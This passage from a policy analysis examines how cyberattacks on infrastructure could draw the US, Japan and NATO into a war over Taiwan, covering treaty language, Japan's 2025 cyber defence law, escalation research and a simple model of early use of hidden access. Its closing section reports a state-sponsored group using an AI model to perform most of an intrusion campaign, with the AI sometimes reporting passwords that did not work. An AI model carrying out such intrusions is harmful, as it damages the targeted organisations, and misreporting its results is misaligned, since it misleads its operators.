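The second step is technically plausible. In July 2023 criminals seeking a ransom stopped container handling at Nagoya, one of Japan's busiest ports, for more than two days. The third step is harder to judge. The Australian Institute of Criminology estimates that cyber sabotage of infrastructure would cost Australia A$1.1 billion per incident, according to the University of Queensland (2025). A government might consider such a loss intolerable without thinking it justified a war.

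An ally could also suffer from an attack on the United States. Canadian officials thought the direct threat to their infrastructure was lower, but expected disruption in the United States to affect Canada because the two countries' systems are connected.

Cyberattacks could bring NATO into a war in the Pacific. NATO's mutual defence clause covers California but not Guam, so a cyberattack on California's power supply could trigger it. Members such as the Netherlands and Canada, which have not promised to defend Taiwan, could then have to decide whether to join a war over it.

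China may try to keep a Taiwan crisis from spreading by limiting its attacks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*, reports that the organisers of a recent exercise on Taiwan warned Washington to prepare for cyberattacks that disrupt civilian life and put pressure on Taipei without starting an open war.

### The treaties and Japan's cyber defence law

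NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) leaves it to the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, to decide "on a case-by-case basis" when a cyberattack would trigger Article 5, the alliance's mutual defence clause. Members also accepted that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" could "in certain circumstances, be considered as amounting to an armed attack", so a series of smaller attacks might be enough to trigger the clause.

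The United States and Japan take a similar position. In the U.S.-Japan Security Consultative Committee's *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee* (2019), ministers affirmed that "a cyber attack could, in certain circumstances, constitute an armed attack" under Article V of their treaty. They would decide whether an attack qualified "on a case-by-case basis, and through close consultations". Australia and the United States had agreed in 2011 to consult each other under their own treaty about serious cyberattacks.

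None of these texts specifies how much damage is enough, and international law has no agreed definition of an armed attack in cyberspace (The Japan Times, 2019). This vagueness should make attackers cautious, since they cannot know what they can safely do. It also gives allies a way to stay out, which reduces the risk of entrapment but may make a threatened member fear abandonment.

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an "active cyber defence" law, which is due to take full effect by 2027. The law lets the government analyse certain data about internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, but not the content of messages. It also lets police access and disable servers used in a serious attack, and lets the armed forces do the same against especially sophisticated foreign operations. An independent body must normally approve such action beforehand.

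The law lets Japan act before the cabinet decides whether the country is at war. Japan could stop an attack on a port before any ships are delayed. But many hijacked servers are in other countries, whose governments might object to Japan acting against them. Chinese commanders could also read a sudden Japanese effort to remove their hackers as preparation for war.

### How often cyberattacks escalate

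In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. About a third led to a cyber response within a year, and most of the responses were minor. Governments generally treated cyber operations as a way to compete without fighting.

*Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, reports a survey experiment that described an attack on the United States to Americans and varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. A president might feel differently after a real cyberattack, but would probably face less public pressure to go to war than after a conventional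 one.

Schneider also studied six wargames that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, American players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun. Their caution before the fighting is reassuring, but their use of cyberattacks afterwards is less so.

The historical record is similarly limited, because few of the 272 operations resembled an attempt to delay a fleet during a crisis. If none of the 272 had caused a war, and the cases were independent and equally risky, the upper bound on the risk per operation would be about 1% by the same 95% standard. But if only ten had resembled such an attack, the upper bound for attacks of that kind would be 26%. Hackers also choose operations that they expect to get away with, so the record is weak evidence about the ones they avoided.

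### Cyberattacks during wars and crises

Recent events suggest that allies can suffer serious cyberattacks without going to war. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems to disrupt Ukrainian communications. The attack also cut off remote control of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, but NATO did not treat it as an armed attack. Later that year, Albania considered invoking NATO's Article 5 after Iranian hackers disrupted its government services, but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead. In December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heating plant. Poland blamed groups linked to Russia, but the power stayed on and NATO did not go to war.

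These attacks did not kill anyone or delay allied forces on their way to a battle. A state already exchanging fire with the attacker may show less restraint. In May 2019, during fighting in Gaza, Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using. Bombing Hamas carried far less risk than striking nuclear-armed China would, so this shows only that governments sometimes respond to hacking with military force. A cyberattack on Japan would probably not start a war by itself, but it could persuade a government already close to joining one to do so.

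### Why hidden access both deters and tempts

If American leaders believe that China could cut off water or power at home, they may hesitate to defend Taiwan. But if Beijing proved it had access to a particular system, the owner could remove that access. An ambiguous hint, like the one reported from Geneva, can make the threat believable without revealing which systems the hackers are in. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations argue that China wants its access both for leverage in peacetime and for use in war, and that the United States lacks a credible deterrent.

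Intruders can lose hidden access at any time, because a company might change its passwords or replace a router. A crisis makes this more likely, since defenders search harder. Chinese commanders who expected war might want to use their access before they lost it.

A simple model shows when early use would pay. Let p be the chance of war if China waits, and s the share of its access that would survive until the war began. Let D be the military value of using all the access now, and W the cost of war. If early use makes war certain, it is worth D − W, while waiting is worth p(sD − W). China does better by acting early when

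D(1 − ps) > (1 − p)W

The table uses illustrative values of 4 for D and 10 for W.

| Chance of war if China waits | Access that survives | Left side | Right side | Does early use pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3.5 | 5 | No |
| 80% | 90% | 1.12 | 2 | No |
| 80% | 25% | 3.2 | 2 | Yes |

With these values, China never gains from using its access early if the chance of war is 60% or less. At 80%, it gains if it expects to lose more than about three-eighths of that access, and this threshold falls as war looks more likely. The allies would therefore be safer removing hackers in calm periods than starting a large search during a crisis. The model may understate China's incentive to act early, because Chinese leaders who believed that cyberattacks rarely escalate would not expect early use to make war certain.

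Wargames also suggest that confidence in hidden access can be dangerous. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a game with 580 players. Some teams had a secret way into their opponent's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Teams that trusted their secret access were more willing to attack the opponent's nuclear forces. Vulnerability encouraged some to delegate or automate decisions, but fear of being hacked did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear command systems are a more extreme target than ports, but commanders could be similarly overconfident about their access to either.

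### What AI changes

AI can now do much of the work of an intrusion. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The AI did 80–90% of the work and people made the main decisions, although it sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. This was a spying operation, but the same methods could help hackers break into infrastructure.

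A year later, on 24 November 2026, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Their activity was also easy to detect, which makes current tools poorly suited to Volt Typhoon's approach, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. It expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

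AI could let China prepare attacks in many allied countries at once, including on small utilities that once seemed not worth the effort. It is harder to predict whether AI would make China more likely to attack early. John Hultquist of Google told Cyber Daily that effective attacks on infrastructure take so long to prepare that hackers must begin in peacetime. If AI shortened preparation to days, Chinese commanders could replace any access they lost and would have less reason to attack early. But defenders can use AI too. A British government pilot found hundreds of possible security problems in the government's own networks, and the NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage if they invest in it. If defenders searched their networks faster during a crisis, China would have less time to use its access, which could give it more reason to attack early.

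AI could also make it harder to tell who was responsible for a cyberattack. Martin reports that the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the same AI hacking tool. If a cyberattack shut down a Japanese port during a blockade of Taiwan, Tokyo might have to decide within days whether the attackers were Chinese officers trying to delay the US Navy or a gang that wanted a ransom.
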